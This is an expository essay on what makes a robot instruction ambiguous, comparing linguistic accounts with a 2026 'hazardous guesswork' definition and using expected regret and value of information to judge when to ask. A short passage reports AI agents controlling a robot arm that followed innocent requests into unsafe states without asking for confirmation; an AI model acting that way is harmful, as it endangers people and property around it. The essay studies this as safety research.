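# Defining Instruction Ambiguity by the Risk of Hazardous Guesswork

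## Ambiguity as a property of words and sentences

Linguists and language technologists usually treat ambiguity as a property of words and sentences. On this view, an expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different definition for robots that work in physical scenes. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if the executor, the person or machine that has to carry it out, would need to make a dangerous guess or ask a question to complete it safely. Some ordinary instructions are ambiguous under one definition but not the other. This raises the questions of which definition an executor should use and what makes a guess dangerous.

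A surgeon might say "Pass me the vial" when there are two vials on the tray, one of them lethal. No word in the order has a double meaning that could explain the danger, but many people would still call it ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), "ambiguous" can mean either doubtful or uncertain, or having several meanings, in ordinary English. Linguists use only the second, narrower sense, and they have developed ways to distinguish this kind of ambiguity from things that resemble it.

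### Lexical, syntactic and scope ambiguity

Textual ambiguity is ambiguity that an expression has regardless of the situation in which someone uses it. The simplest kind is lexical ambiguity, where one word has two meanings. For example, "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment.

In syntactic ambiguity, the words keep their meanings but can be grouped in more than one way. "Superfluous hair remover" can mean a remover of superfluous hair or an unneeded hair remover, depending on whether "superfluous" modifies "hair" or "hair remover".

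Scope ambiguity concerns the order in which words such as "every" and "a" apply. "Every woman squeezed a man" can mean that each woman squeezed some man or other:

∀x (woman(x) → ∃y (man(y) ∧ squeezed(x, y)))

It can also mean that there was one particular man whom all the women squeezed:

∃y (man(y) ∧ ∀x (woman(x) → squeezed(x, y)))

The two formulas contain the same parts in a different order. A workplace rule such as "Every technician must report to a supervisor" has the same two readings. Either all technicians must report to the same supervisor, or each may report to a different one.

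### Vagueness and generality

Two other properties leave an expression open without giving it a second meaning. One is vagueness, which means having borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "large" and "near" are vague in the same way. In *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, the computational linguist Poesio adopts the semanticist Pinkal's rule of thumb that an expression is ambiguous if people see a few separate ways to make it precise, and vague if they see a continuous range.

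Generality is easy to mistake for ambiguity. A general expression has one meaning that leaves details open, as "vehicle" leaves open the kind of vehicle. The standard example is from Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), still the usual reference on the subject. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, whether she took office last week or years ago, and whether she is left-handed. The sentence doesn't have a separate meaning for each combination. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that a difference in how people can understand a sentence is necessary but not sufficient for ambiguity.

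The line between openness and ambiguity can be fine. In *Dimensions of Ambiguity*, the computer scientist Norvig compares two promises. "I'll do it tomorrow" is merely open about whether the speaker means the morning or the afternoon. But "I'll do it next Friday", said on a Sunday, is ambiguous for many speakers, because it could mean five days away or twelve.

Generality can also cause practical trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer's order for filet mignon, which does not specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. The customer will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop, even though "filet mignon" means the same thing in both places.

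### Testing the order for the vial

Because intuition is unreliable here, linguists use tests. One family, the identity tests, relies on the fact that a phrase used once for two subjects must have the same sense for both. Zwicky and Sadock use the example "Morton tossed down his lunch", which can mean that Morton ate the food quickly or that he threw it to the ground. "Oliver tossed down his lunch" has the same two meanings. If "tossed down" were merely general, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" would fit four situations, including the two in which one man eats and the other throws. But the sentence can only mean that both ate or that both threw, and a mixed reading works only as a joke, so "tossed down" is ambiguous.

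A general expression, unlike an ambiguous one, can cover different kinds of cases in a single use. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" is acceptable even if she has held the office for years and became prominent as a composer only last week.

The same test applies to "vial". Suppose Ana picks up a vial of herbal extract and Ben picks up a vial of anaesthetic. "Ana picked up a vial, and so did Ben" is then true and doesn't sound like a pun. The sentence allows this mixed reading, so "vial" has a single sense that leaves the contents open. A second test, for contradiction, gives the same result. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true if the speaker means that a riverbank isn't a financial institution, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true. "That vial isn't a vial" is a contradiction too.

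The test's result depends on its wording. If "the vial" replaces "a vial", the sentence becomes "Ana picked up the vial, and so did Ben", and the mixed reading disappears because both people now seem to have handled the same vial. A careless tester would report an ambiguity, a mistake Zwicky and Sadock warn against. In the sentence about the sister who is both minister and composer, "my sister" cannot be an older sister in one half and a younger sister in the other, because the phrase must refer to the same person in both. This restriction on reference is not evidence of how many senses "sister" has.

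The rest of the order is no more ambiguous than its noun. "Pass" has several dictionary senses, as in passing an exam or passing a lorry on the motorway, but only the sense of handing over fits when a recipient and an object follow the verb. Grammar often removes ambiguity in this way. In the encyclopedia's example, "I want to see you duck", "duck" cannot mean the bird. The words of the order can be grouped in only one way, and it contains no "every" whose scope could vary. "Me" refers to a different person with each speaker, but linguists call this context sensitivity and treat it as one meaning with a changing reference.

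By these tests, "Pass me the vial" is unambiguous whether the tray holds one vial, two or none. Only the number of objects that fit the description changes. Similarly, people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, which the encyclopedia lists as a loose use of the word.

Identity tests cannot detect a second sense that falls wholly inside the first, as when "dog" means either any canine or a male one, because the broad sense fits every situation that the narrow one fits. The contradiction test can help there, since "That dog isn't a dog" can be true of a female. Identity tests also find too much ambiguity in sarcasm and metaphor. Zwicky and Sadock show that the tests would classify "Grobman is a real genius" as ambiguous between genius and idiot, and they attribute this to people carrying an ironic tone from one clause to the next. Neither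 weakness affects the vial example, because the extract and anaesthetic senses exclude each other and the surgeon is not being ironic.

### What language technology has measured

Engineers who build language software adopted the linguist's picture of ambiguity, along with the convenient assumption that each use of an expression has a unique intended interpretation, which the reader can recover from the context. Poesio and Artstein (2008) observed in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Ambiguity and Semantic Judgments* that most computational and psycholinguistic studies make this assumption. Resolving an ambiguity then means choosing the one correct interpretation from several candidates.

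The clearest case is word sense disambiguation, in which a system chooses the sense of a word in a passage from a fixed list, normally that of WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. In 2017 researchers merged five older collections of labelled text into a common benchmark, and for years the best systems scored about 79 to 83 per cent on it.

Models have since passed that plateau. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 items, after three professional lexicographers had reviewed the doubtful labels. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chose the right sense 95.6 per cent of the time. The same answers would have scored 85.4 per cent against the original labels, so about ten points of apparent error came from mistakes in those labels.

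One corrected error involved a description of an old stone church "amid the fields" of rural England. WordNet lists seventeen senses of "field", and the correction changed the label from open, level country to cleared and usually enclosed farmland. On the hardest items, the lexicographers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.537 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that competent readers do not reliably separate, the top models reached almost 99 per cent. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many senses a word has. How ambiguous a text is therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides word senses.

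Some recent work does not assume that an ambiguous word has a single right meaning in context. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a shared task in which systems read a five-sentence story containing a word with several meanings and rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible people would find one of those meanings. The ratings from GPT-4o, by then an old model, had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings.

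*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a corpus of Chinese sentences covering 18 grammatical patterns that can have more than one reading, and uses it to test whether models can identify the ambiguous sentences.

The difference between ambiguity and generality also appears in the internal representations of language models. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had replaced pairs of words with invented ones. The artificial ambiguous word "structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmalade", and the artificial general word "papango" stood for both "mango" and "papaya". The representations of words like "structalade" settled on the meaning that suited the context, while those of words like "papango" did not settle on either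 one. Part of the contrast may come from the design, since mangoes and papayas appear in much the same sentences, which gives a model little to distinguish them by. But an executor who hears "the vial" also has nothing in the text to help them choose.

In all these projects, from the sense labels of 2017 to the story ratings of 2026, systems get only text as evidence. The projects therefore could not capture the difficulty of an order that is hard because of what is on the tray. Language technologists call such cases "underspecified". *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) describes underspecified sentences as leaving open possibilities that non-linguistic information may fill in, and adds that people in the field sometimes use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" interchangeably.

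### Ambiguity that nobody notices

The number of possible meanings is also a poor guide to confusion. In *Interpretation Under Ambiguity*, Norvig gives the sentence "I drank a glass of port". It is technically ambiguous because "port" can also mean a harbour or the left side of a ship, but ordinary listeners don't notice. They do notice the ambiguity in "I saw her duck", which has two about equally plausible readings. Norvig reports a suggestion by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, that ambiguity is a matter of degree, and that a sentence is more ambiguous when its two most likely interpretations are closer in likelihood.

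In 1995 Poesio used this observation to distinguish semantic ambiguity, which is a property of a language's grammar, from perceived ambiguity, which occurs when a listener in a particular situation arrives at more than one interpretation of an utterance. Most sentences, perhaps all, are semantically ambiguous, though typically only linguistic research reveals it. Poesio's example is a sentence about politicians fooling most voters on most issues most of the time. It would have hundreds of thousands of readings if every ordering of its scope words counted, yet people understand it without effort.

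Neither semantic nor perceived ambiguity is a reliable guide to when someone carrying out an instruction should ask for clarification. If they asked about every semantic ambiguity, they would constantly ask needless questions about harbours and ships. Perceived ambiguity depends on what they notice, so an assistant who has seen only one of the two vials will notice no ambiguity and hand it over, even though it may be the wrong one.

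Poesio did consider executors. The paper grew out of TRAINS, a University of Rochester project on conversations about practical tasks, in which a user and a computer plan the movement of railway engines and freight. If the user types "move the engine to Avon" after the two have been discussing two different engines, Poesio wants the system to recognise the ambiguity and ask for clarification rather than make a plausible guess. This case is like that of the vial on the tray, but without the danger. Poesio also counts reference, alongside word sense and scope, as a source of semantic ambiguity, so the surgeon's order is unambiguous only for those who count senses.

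### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Ding and colleagues describe their definition as one from "a pragmatic perspective", and "pragmatic" has two meanings that are easily confused. In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of what people convey by using a sentence in a particular setting. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability, but at a dinner table it is a request. In his essay on the dimensions of ambiguity, Norvig treats listing a sentence's possible meanings as the linguist's job and choosing the right one as a problem for pragmatics or artificial intelligence. In everyday English, being pragmatic means judging things by their practical results.

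The newer definition considers both the context of an instruction and the consequences of misreading it. Whether "the vial" picks out one object depends on the scene, so it is a question of pragmatics in the linguist's sense. A theory of meaning in context cannot determine whether a wrong choice would do harm, because that depends on the results of the choice.

Ding and colleagues contrast their work with traditional language processing's focus on "intrinsic textual ambiguity". That description suits sense lists and collections of ambiguous structures, but it would not suit linguistics and the philosophy of language as a whole, which have long studied context. In 1966 the philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested that sentences with descriptions of the form "the so-and-so" might be "pragmatically ambiguous", because what the speaker does with the description depends on the speaker's intentions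 and not on a double meaning in the words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke and John Searle thought the idea confused. They held that a sentence either has two meanings, and is ambiguous in the plain sense, or has one meaning, which the speaker is using to convey something further. By that standard, the surgeon's order has one meaning, and it is unclear only which vial the surgeon has in mind.

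How serious a mistake would be is not a factor in that dispute or in Poesio's definition of perceived ambiguity. An instruction that could send an engine to the wrong town and one that could put the wrong drug in a syringe would both count as having two interpretations where the speaker intended one.

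## The definition by hazardous guesswork, clause by clause

Ding and colleagues, three researchers at Peking University, define ambiguity partly by how serious a mistake would be. Their paper opens with the surgeon's order for a vial. The surgeon gives the order to a robot, and the tray holds two vials, one of a harmless herbal extract and one of a lethal anaesthetic.

The scene is invented, but patients have died from a similar mix-up. *Tranexamic acid at cesarean delivery* describes cases in which staff meant to inject a local anaesthetic into a woman's spine and instead injected tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. Tranexamic acid is highly toxic to nerves, and about half of such errors are fatal. According to a case report, *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, about a quarter of reported anaesthesia errors involve injecting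 into the spine a drug meant to go elsewhere, often because two vials look alike. Staff in these cases mistook one vial for another rather than misunderstanding an order, so the cases show how dangerous a wrong vial can be, but not how often unclear orders are to blame. They also show that the danger of a vial depends on how someone uses it, since tranexamic acid saves lives when injected into a vein.

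### What each clause covers

Under the definition, an instruction is ambiguous if "insufficient information or vague descriptions compel an agent" either to rely on "hazardous guesswork" or to ask for clarification "to ensure safe completion". It is slightly unclear whether the last phrase applies only to asking or also to guessing. Ding and colleagues are plainer in their prompt for a model that applies the definition, where they instruct it to answer "ambiguous" only when safe execution would require clarification or a risky guess.

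The risk must come from missing information or a vague description. "The vial" lacks the information needed to tell the two vials apart, and "the large chair" is vague in a room with several fairly large chairs. Words with two meanings can also qualify. "Bring me the bat" lacks necessary information in a room with both a stuffed animal bat and a sports bat, but not in a room with only one of them. A robot with a weak grip might drop the vial, but that risk doesn't make the instruction ambiguous because it doesn't come from the wording.

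This clause also excludes instructions that are clear but dangerous. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested AI agents that control a robot arm. In one task, the user asks the agent to flip a switch, which would heat up a soldering iron that is lying on a wooden desk. The instruction is complete, but following it could start a fire. A careful executor would ask the user to confirm the instruction, but would not need to ask which object the user meant, unlike the robot at the surgeon's tray.

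*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots hold back when they should, treats these as separate reasons not to act. Its prompt lists instructions with several plausible referents and instructions that lack a detail, but also instructions that assume something visibly false, are physically impossible or would be unsafe. An executor that checked only for ambiguity could miss many of the unsafe ones. When Sun and Zhang tested innocent requests that had dangerous results, current models reached an unsafe state in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its settings, and none of the models declined or asked for confirmation.

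The word "compel" excludes cases in which the executor can find out what it needs by itself. If the labels on the vials face away from the robot, it can turn the vials round. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) argues that a robot should sometimes look again before it asks, because asking the user cannot reveal an object that the robot has never seen. But while looking can show the robot that there are two medicines on the tray, it can't show which one the surgeon means.

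If looking doesn't help, the executor has to guess or ask. Whether a guess is hazardous depends on what could follow from it when it is made, so a lucky result doesn't make it safe. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, uses the term "safety-by-luck" for a model that misses an ambiguity and happens to choose the less risky interpretation. A robot that grabs the extract without thinking has made a hazardous guess even if the surgeon wanted the extract. Asking counts toward ambiguity only when safety requires it. Otherwise, a nervous executor could make any instruction ambiguous by asking about it. Poesio's planning example with two engines therefore falls outside the definition if sending the wrong engine to Avon would only waste time, even though he wants the system to ask.

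Both words in "safe completion" matter. Leaving both vials on the tray may be safe, but it doesn't complete the task. "Safe" excludes vagueness that affects only taste or quality, such as "clean the table", which Ding and colleagues treat as acceptable. But they don't define "safe", or specify how likely or severe a harm must be. Sun and Zhang do list unsafe outcomes, including damage to property as well as injury to people. In an office with two old laptops, "Throw out the old laptop" is ambiguous if damage to property counts, but probably not if only injury does.

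### Why the scene is part of what is judged

Ding and colleagues describe the task of detecting ambiguity as a function:

F(S, T) = y

Here S is a three-dimensional scene, T is the text of an instruction, and y is either "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". Because the scene is an input, the same sentence can be ambiguous in one room and unambiguous in another. For example, they classify "Please give me the new bicycle" as unambiguous in a room with a single bicycle, but it would be ambiguous in a bicycle shop. Extra words can also remove the ambiguity. "The chair" is unclear in a room with six chairs, but "the chair by the window" is clear if only one chair is by the window.

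People can also remove an ambiguity by changing the scene instead of the words. *Tranexamic acid at cesarean delivery* recommends that hospitals store the drug separately from anaesthetics, preferably outside the operating room. If only one vial is on the tray, "Pass me the vial" can only refer to that vial.

Danger also depends on the scene. *GuardianBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots, tests whether a model can tell before acting that an otherwise ordinary instruction is physically unsafe in the scene it observes. Sun and Zhang give the example of turning on an induction cooker, which is routine unless the pot on it is empty. Applying the hazardous-guesswork definition therefore requires knowing the scene, both to find out which objects the speaker could mean and to work out what would happen if the executor chose the wrong one.

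The function has no input for earlier conversation. If the surgeon said a minute ago, "I'll need the anaesthetic next," then "Pass me the vial" is clear to anyone who heard it, even though the tray and the sentence haven't changed. A practical version would need to include what the speaker has already said, either as part of the scene or as a separate input.

### The four types

Ding and colleagues distinguish four types of ambiguity. Three of them, instance, attribute and spatial ambiguity, are forms of referential ambiguity, where it is unclear which object the instruction refers to. The fourth, action ambiguity, is their term for execution ambiguity, where the object is clear but the verb allows mutually exclusive actions.

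| Type | What is unclear | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Which of several objects of the same kind is meant | "The cup", in a room with several cups |
| Attribute | Which object a subjective or relative adjective picks out | "The nice book"; "the large chair" |
| Spatial | Whose viewpoint a spatial term depends on | "Turn on the lamp to the left of the desk" |
| Action | Which of several incompatible actions the verb calls for | "Deal with the cup", which could mean to set it upright, move it or discard it |

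Linguists would not call most of these examples ambiguous. "Cup" is general, "large" is vague, and "left" is context-sensitive. Ding and colleagues group these cases together because they all leave an executor unable to tell which object to handle or what to do with it.

The boundaries between the types are loose. One of the paper's examples of spatial ambiguity is "Move the chair near the table", but "near" doesn't change with the observer's viewpoint as "left" does. The instruction is ambiguous because several chairs are about equally close to the table. An instruction can also belong to more than one type. "Please handle the larger chair to the left of the table" can have attribute, spatial and action ambiguity at once.

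The action type is the hardest to apply consistently. Ding and colleagues include "Clean the desk" as an example in their prompt for generating ambiguous instructions, because it could mean wiping the surface, dusting it, organising the items or removing clutter. Yet they treat "clean the table" as clear.

None of the four types mentions harm. The paper also gives the example "Please move the comfortable couch closer to the wall", in a room with several couches. Moving the wrong couch would be annoying but rarely dangerous.

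### The argument for the definition

The paper's reasons for the definition are spread over several sections. They amount to the following argument:

1. An executor that acts on the wrong interpretation of an instruction in the physical world can cause serious harm.
2. Whether an instruction has more than one plausible interpretation often depends on the scene as well as the words.
3. Most systems assume that instructions are clear and look for the best match, so they have no way to notice when an instruction is unclear.
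4. Systems that do allow for unclear instructions either make a best guess or ask when their own confidence is low. But a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction and hesitate over a clear one.
5. Some vagueness is acceptable, and a useful definition should leave it out.

An instruction should count as ambiguous if, in the given scene, a system would have to make a hazardous guess or ask a question to complete it safely. The system should use evidence from the scene to check for this before it acts.

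Ding and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a question someone might ask a smart-home system: "Was the stove in the kitchen turned off when I left?" The system detects that the main stovetop is off and answers yes, but it misses a portable induction cooktop that is still on in a corner. The answer is correct for one version of the question, but the user now wrongly believes the kitchen is safe.

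The fourth premise criticizes methods that infer ambiguity from a model's own confidence. A model that confidently assumes the surgeon means the nearest vial won't ask which one, however dangerous the other vial is. The paper doesn't directly measure how often this happens. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) has since provided related evidence for written questions. It tested 16 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty, and all 16 became worse at separating good responses from bad ones when the test included questions with key details removed.

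The first four premises make a good case for checking the scene and not relying on confidence alone, but they don't show that harm belongs in the definition of ambiguity. That step depends on the fifth premise, which an executor could also satisfy by calling every unclear instruction ambiguous and then using the possible harm to decide whether to ask.

### The uniqueness criterion

After describing the four types, Ding and colleagues add a second criterion, which they present as based on what came before. An instruction is unambiguous only if it picks out a single target object or a fixed set of them, and its main action has no conflicting interpretations.

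The part about targets resembles a much older idea. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) studied how a computer should describe an object so that a person can identify it. In their account, every property in the description must apply to the intended object, and every other object the hearer is attending to must lack at least one of those properties. "The vial" fails the second condition because the extract and the anaesthetic are both in vials, and adding "of anaesthetic" fixes this by ruling out the vial of extract.

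Harm plays no part in these conditions or in the uniqueness criterion, which creates a conflict with the hazardous-guesswork definition. Let A mean that an instruction is ambiguous, H that safe completion would require a hazardous guess or a question, and U that the instruction has a unique target and no conflicting actions. The definition and the prompt together make A and H equivalent:

A ↔ H

The uniqueness criterion makes every instruction that lacks U ambiguous:

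¬U → A

It follows that every instruction that lacks U is hazardous:

¬U → H

But this is false. Suppose there are two identical, clean, empty cups on a shelf, and someone says, "Bring me the cup." The instruction doesn't pick out a single cup, but the executor can safely bring either one. It is therefore ambiguous by the uniqueness criterion but unambiguous by the hazardous-guesswork definition. Ding and colleagues follow the uniqueness criterion in such cases. They list "bring me the cup", in a room with several cups, among the ambiguities that their system sometimes misses.

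Other roboticists also use uniqueness as the test for ambiguity. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) treats "bring me a drink" as ambiguous when there are several drinks, because the robot cannot identify the target. Asking may be worthwhile there because people care what they drink, but their safety is not normally at stake.

The two criteria can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a chemist tells a robot, "Warm the flask." There is only one flask on the bench, and "warm" has only one relevant meaning. The flask has no label, and its liquid is safe at 40 degrees but gives off toxic fumes at 90. The instruction meets the uniqueness criterion, but the robot still has to ask for a temperature or make a dangerous guess.

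Almost any verb leaves details open. "Pick up the cup" doesn't specify the speed, the grip or the path of the arm, and a robot can't use two speeds at once. A defender of the criterion could reply that warming to 40 degrees and warming to 90 are conflicting interpretations of "warm", but if every such difference counted as a conflict, hardly any instruction would be unambiguous. The criterion would depend on harm after all if it counted only the dangerous differences.

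The uniqueness criterion is still useful as a quick first check, because counting possible targets is easier than predicting consequences. But an executor that relied on it alone would ask needless questions about cups and fail to ask about the flask.

### Whether ambiguity is objective

Ding and colleagues want a robot to check first whether an instruction is "objectively ambiguous" in its environment, regardless of how confident the robot is. The function F(S, T) fits this aim, since it has no input for the executor. But the definition depends on what an agent has to do to complete the task safely, which varies between agents. A nurse who has assisted with the same operation a hundred times may know that the surgeon needs the anaesthetic at this point, while a robot new to the operating room, with the same tray in front of it, would have to guess or ask.

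Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", whose correct answers are Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. World ambiguity is the size of W, the set of all correct answers, so here |W| = 2. Model ambiguity is the size of M, the set of correct answers that a particular model knows and can give, so |M| = 1 for a model that knows only the 2016 film. In their tests, more capable models tended to be able to give more of the correct answers, but even the best one fell well short of the full number.

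Possible targets are better counted by what is in the world, so Ding and colleagues are right to look beyond the model's own view. Tang and colleagues argue that a model's response should depend on the alternatives available to it, because it cannot meaningfully act on one it doesn't know. This is reasonable advice for choosing among known answers, but poor advice for deciding whether an instruction is safe to follow. A robot that has seen only one of the two vials, like the model that knows only one film, is unaware of the alternative, so it is the one most likely to hand over the wrong drug without asking.

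World ambiguity doesn't explain the difference between the nurse and the robot, however. Both can see two vials, but only the nurse knows which one the operation calls for. Part of the difficulty is that "objective" can mean two things. It can mean that something is the same for every executor, or that it doesn't depend on how confident the executor feels. Whether a bridge is too low for a lorry depends on the lorry, but the driver's confidence makes no difference. Ambiguity could be objective in this second sense if the function had a third input, E, for what the executor knows and can find out:

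F(S, T, E) = y

The instruction would then be ambiguous for the robot but not for the nurse. The objection about confidence would still apply, because a robot that had high confidence in the nearest vial would still be guessing.

Dale and Reiter made a similar addition to their own account. Besides the two conditions on the description, they require that the hearer know, or be able to perceive easily, that the description fits only the intended object. In their example, which comes from the computer scientist Douglas Appelt, a passenger tells a stranger on a bus, "Get off one stop before I do." The description fits exactly one stop, but the stranger can't tell which one without further help.

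The alternative is to keep two inputs and assume a standard executor who can see the whole scene and knows what a competent person in the role knows, but cannot read the speaker's mind. Each instruction would then have one label per scene, which makes systems easier to compare. But a label based on a competent person's knowledge can mislead a machine that knows less. "Give her the tranexamic acid" is clear to an anaesthetist, who knows that the drug must not go into the spine. A robot that doesn't know this could identify the right vial and still kill the patient by injecting the drug into her spine.

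## Measuring how hazardous a guess is

The hazardous-guesswork definition must distinguish hazardous guesses from ordinary ones, but Ding and colleagues don't give a threshold. A robot that is 99 per cent sure which vial the surgeon wants is still guessing, and so is a robot that might bring the wrong cup. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard measure that applies to both cases.

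The measure uses a probability P(g) for each reading g of the instruction, given everything the executor knows about the scene and the speaker. It also uses a utility U(g, a) for how good the result would be if the speaker meant g and the executor took action a. The loss from a wrong act is the difference between its utility and that of the best act. Asking also reduces utility by an amount c, which includes the effects of the delay and the speaker's effort.

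The expected regret of an action a is the average loss from taking it instead of acting with full knowledge of what the speaker meant:

R(a) = Σ P(g) × [max U(g, b) − U(g, a)]

The sum runs over all the readings, and max U(g, b) is the utility of the best action b under reading g. The bracket is zero if a is the best action under g. Regret grows with both the chance of a mistake and the size of the loss, so a small chance of a lethal mistake can outweigh a large chance of a trivial one. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to model when people ask for clarification.

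### What an answer is worth

Expected regret also sets the most utility that an executor should give up to get an answer. Suppose the surgeon could tell the robot exactly which vial to pass. The robot would take the best action under whichever reading was true, so its expected utility before hearing the answer would be Σ P(g) × max U(g, b). Without the answer, the robot has to choose one action for all the readings, and the best choice, a*, has an expected utility of Σ P(g) × U(g, a*). The difference between the two sums is the expected value of perfect information, which is the same expression as R(a*).

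The two are equal only for the best available guess. A worse guess has higher regret because some of the loss comes from choosing badly rather than from a lack of information.

Health economists use the same calculation to decide which research to fund. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information has value only if it changes the decision. If the robot is about to pass the extract and the surgeon says "the extract", asking has improved nothing, so all the value of asking comes from the times when the answer would make the robot pick up the other vial.

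An executor who knows the true reading can always do at least as well as one who has only a clue to it, so a real question is worth at most as much as perfect information. So if the expected regret of the best guess is less than c, no question is worth asking.

### The cup and the vial

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong object, and that asking carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for bringing the wrong cup is 2, the expected regret is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the robot should bring a cup without asking. If the penalty for bringing the wrong vial is 1,000, the expected regret is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it should ask.

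The robot is equally unsure in both cases, but it should tolerate far more doubt about the cups than about the vial. It should ask about the vial whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in a thousand. It never has a reason to ask about the two cups, because its better guess is wrong at most half the time and so has a regret of at most 1.

These figures assume that asking always leads the robot to the right vial. If it mishears the surgeon's answer and passes the wrong vial 5 per cent of the time, the average loss is 50. Asking then reduces the average loss by 50 instead of 100, which is still far more than the loss from asking itself.

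### Safe defaults

The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose the surgeon is equally likely to want either vial. Wrongly passing the anaesthetic could kill the patient, so it gets a harm score of 1,000, while wrongly passing the extract only causes a delay and gets a score of 20.

| Robot's action | Loss if the surgeon wants the extract | Loss if the surgeon wants the anaesthetic | Expected regret |
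|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the extract | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Pass the anaesthetic | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

Passing the extract is a safe default, an action that does little harm even if it is wrong. It lowers the expected regret from 500 to 10, even though the two readings are still equally likely and the surgeon will get the wrong vial half the time. Asking carries a penalty of 1, so it is still better than either guess. But if the surgeon were too busy to answer and an interruption carried a penalty of 15, the robot should pass the extract.

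A safe default also limits how hazardous a guess can be. With these losses, the robot should pass the anaesthetic without asking only if it is more than 98 per cent sure that the surgeon wants it. The regret of its best guess stays below 20 whatever the odds, but could be as high as 500 if both mistakes had a loss of 1,000.

Whether the order calls for "hazardous guesswork" depends on which guess we evaluate. Ding and colleagues worry about a robot that "might arbitrarily select an object", and a robot that chose a vial at random would have an expected regret of 255. But their definition applies only when missing information forces the executor to guess dangerously, and nothing forces this robot to choose the anaesthetic, so it makes more sense to judge an instruction by the best guess available. The phrase "safe completion" counts against this reading, since a default that fails half the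 time is safe but often doesn't complete the task.

How safe a default is depends on the scene. If the patient were waking up during the operation, the harm from withholding the anaesthetic could be far greater than 20.

Refusing to act can also serve as a default. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot that chooses between executing an instruction, asking about it and refusing it, using costs set by its operator:

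| | Clear, feasible and permitted | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe or not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot is unsure only whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, then under these costs it should ask when the chance that the instruction is unsafe exceeds about 5 per cent, and refuse when that chance exceeds 60 per cent. But executing an ambiguous instruction has a cost of 5 whether the objects are cups or vials. An operator who cared about the difference would have to split the column for ambiguous instructions according to what the robot might get wrong.

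### Hazardous is not the same as worth asking about

It is right to ask whenever a guess's expected regret exceeds the burden of asking, but this comparison doesn't measure how hazardous the guess is.

Suppose a guest asks a robot for a drink, and the robot can't tell whether they want tea or coffee. The penalty is 2 for serving the wrong drink and 0.5 for asking. If both drinks are equally likely, the regret of guessing is 1, so the robot should ask, although nobody is in danger. In an emergency, the robot may be right to make a hazardous guess. If the patient is bleeding and stopping to ask about the vial has a penalty of 200, a robot facing a regret of 100 should act without asking, even though its guess is just as hazardous as before.

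A better definition of "hazardous" counts only losses from harm, and calls the best guess at completing the task hazardous if its expected harm exceeds a fixed limit. The downsides of asking then affect what the executor should do, but not whether the guess is hazardous. Someone still has to choose the limit, and it would probably be lower in an operating room than in a warehouse.

### Letting the stakes decide how much to ask

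Some AI agents already use this kind of calculation to decide when to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. They estimate ambiguity and risk separately and combine them only when the agent has to decide, whereas the hazardous-guesswork definition merges the two into one label.

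Their agent uses a language model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. The model then proposes several questions with a fixed set of answers and predicts how the user would reply in each case. The value of a question q is the expected utility of the best action after the reply, minus the expected utility of the best action now:

VoI(q) = V(after q) − V(now)

The agent finds the question with the largest VoI(q) − c. It asks that question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

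Dong and colleagues paired two guessing games to test whether the agent responds to stakes. In the low-stakes game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the high-stakes game, it had to choose among 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points.

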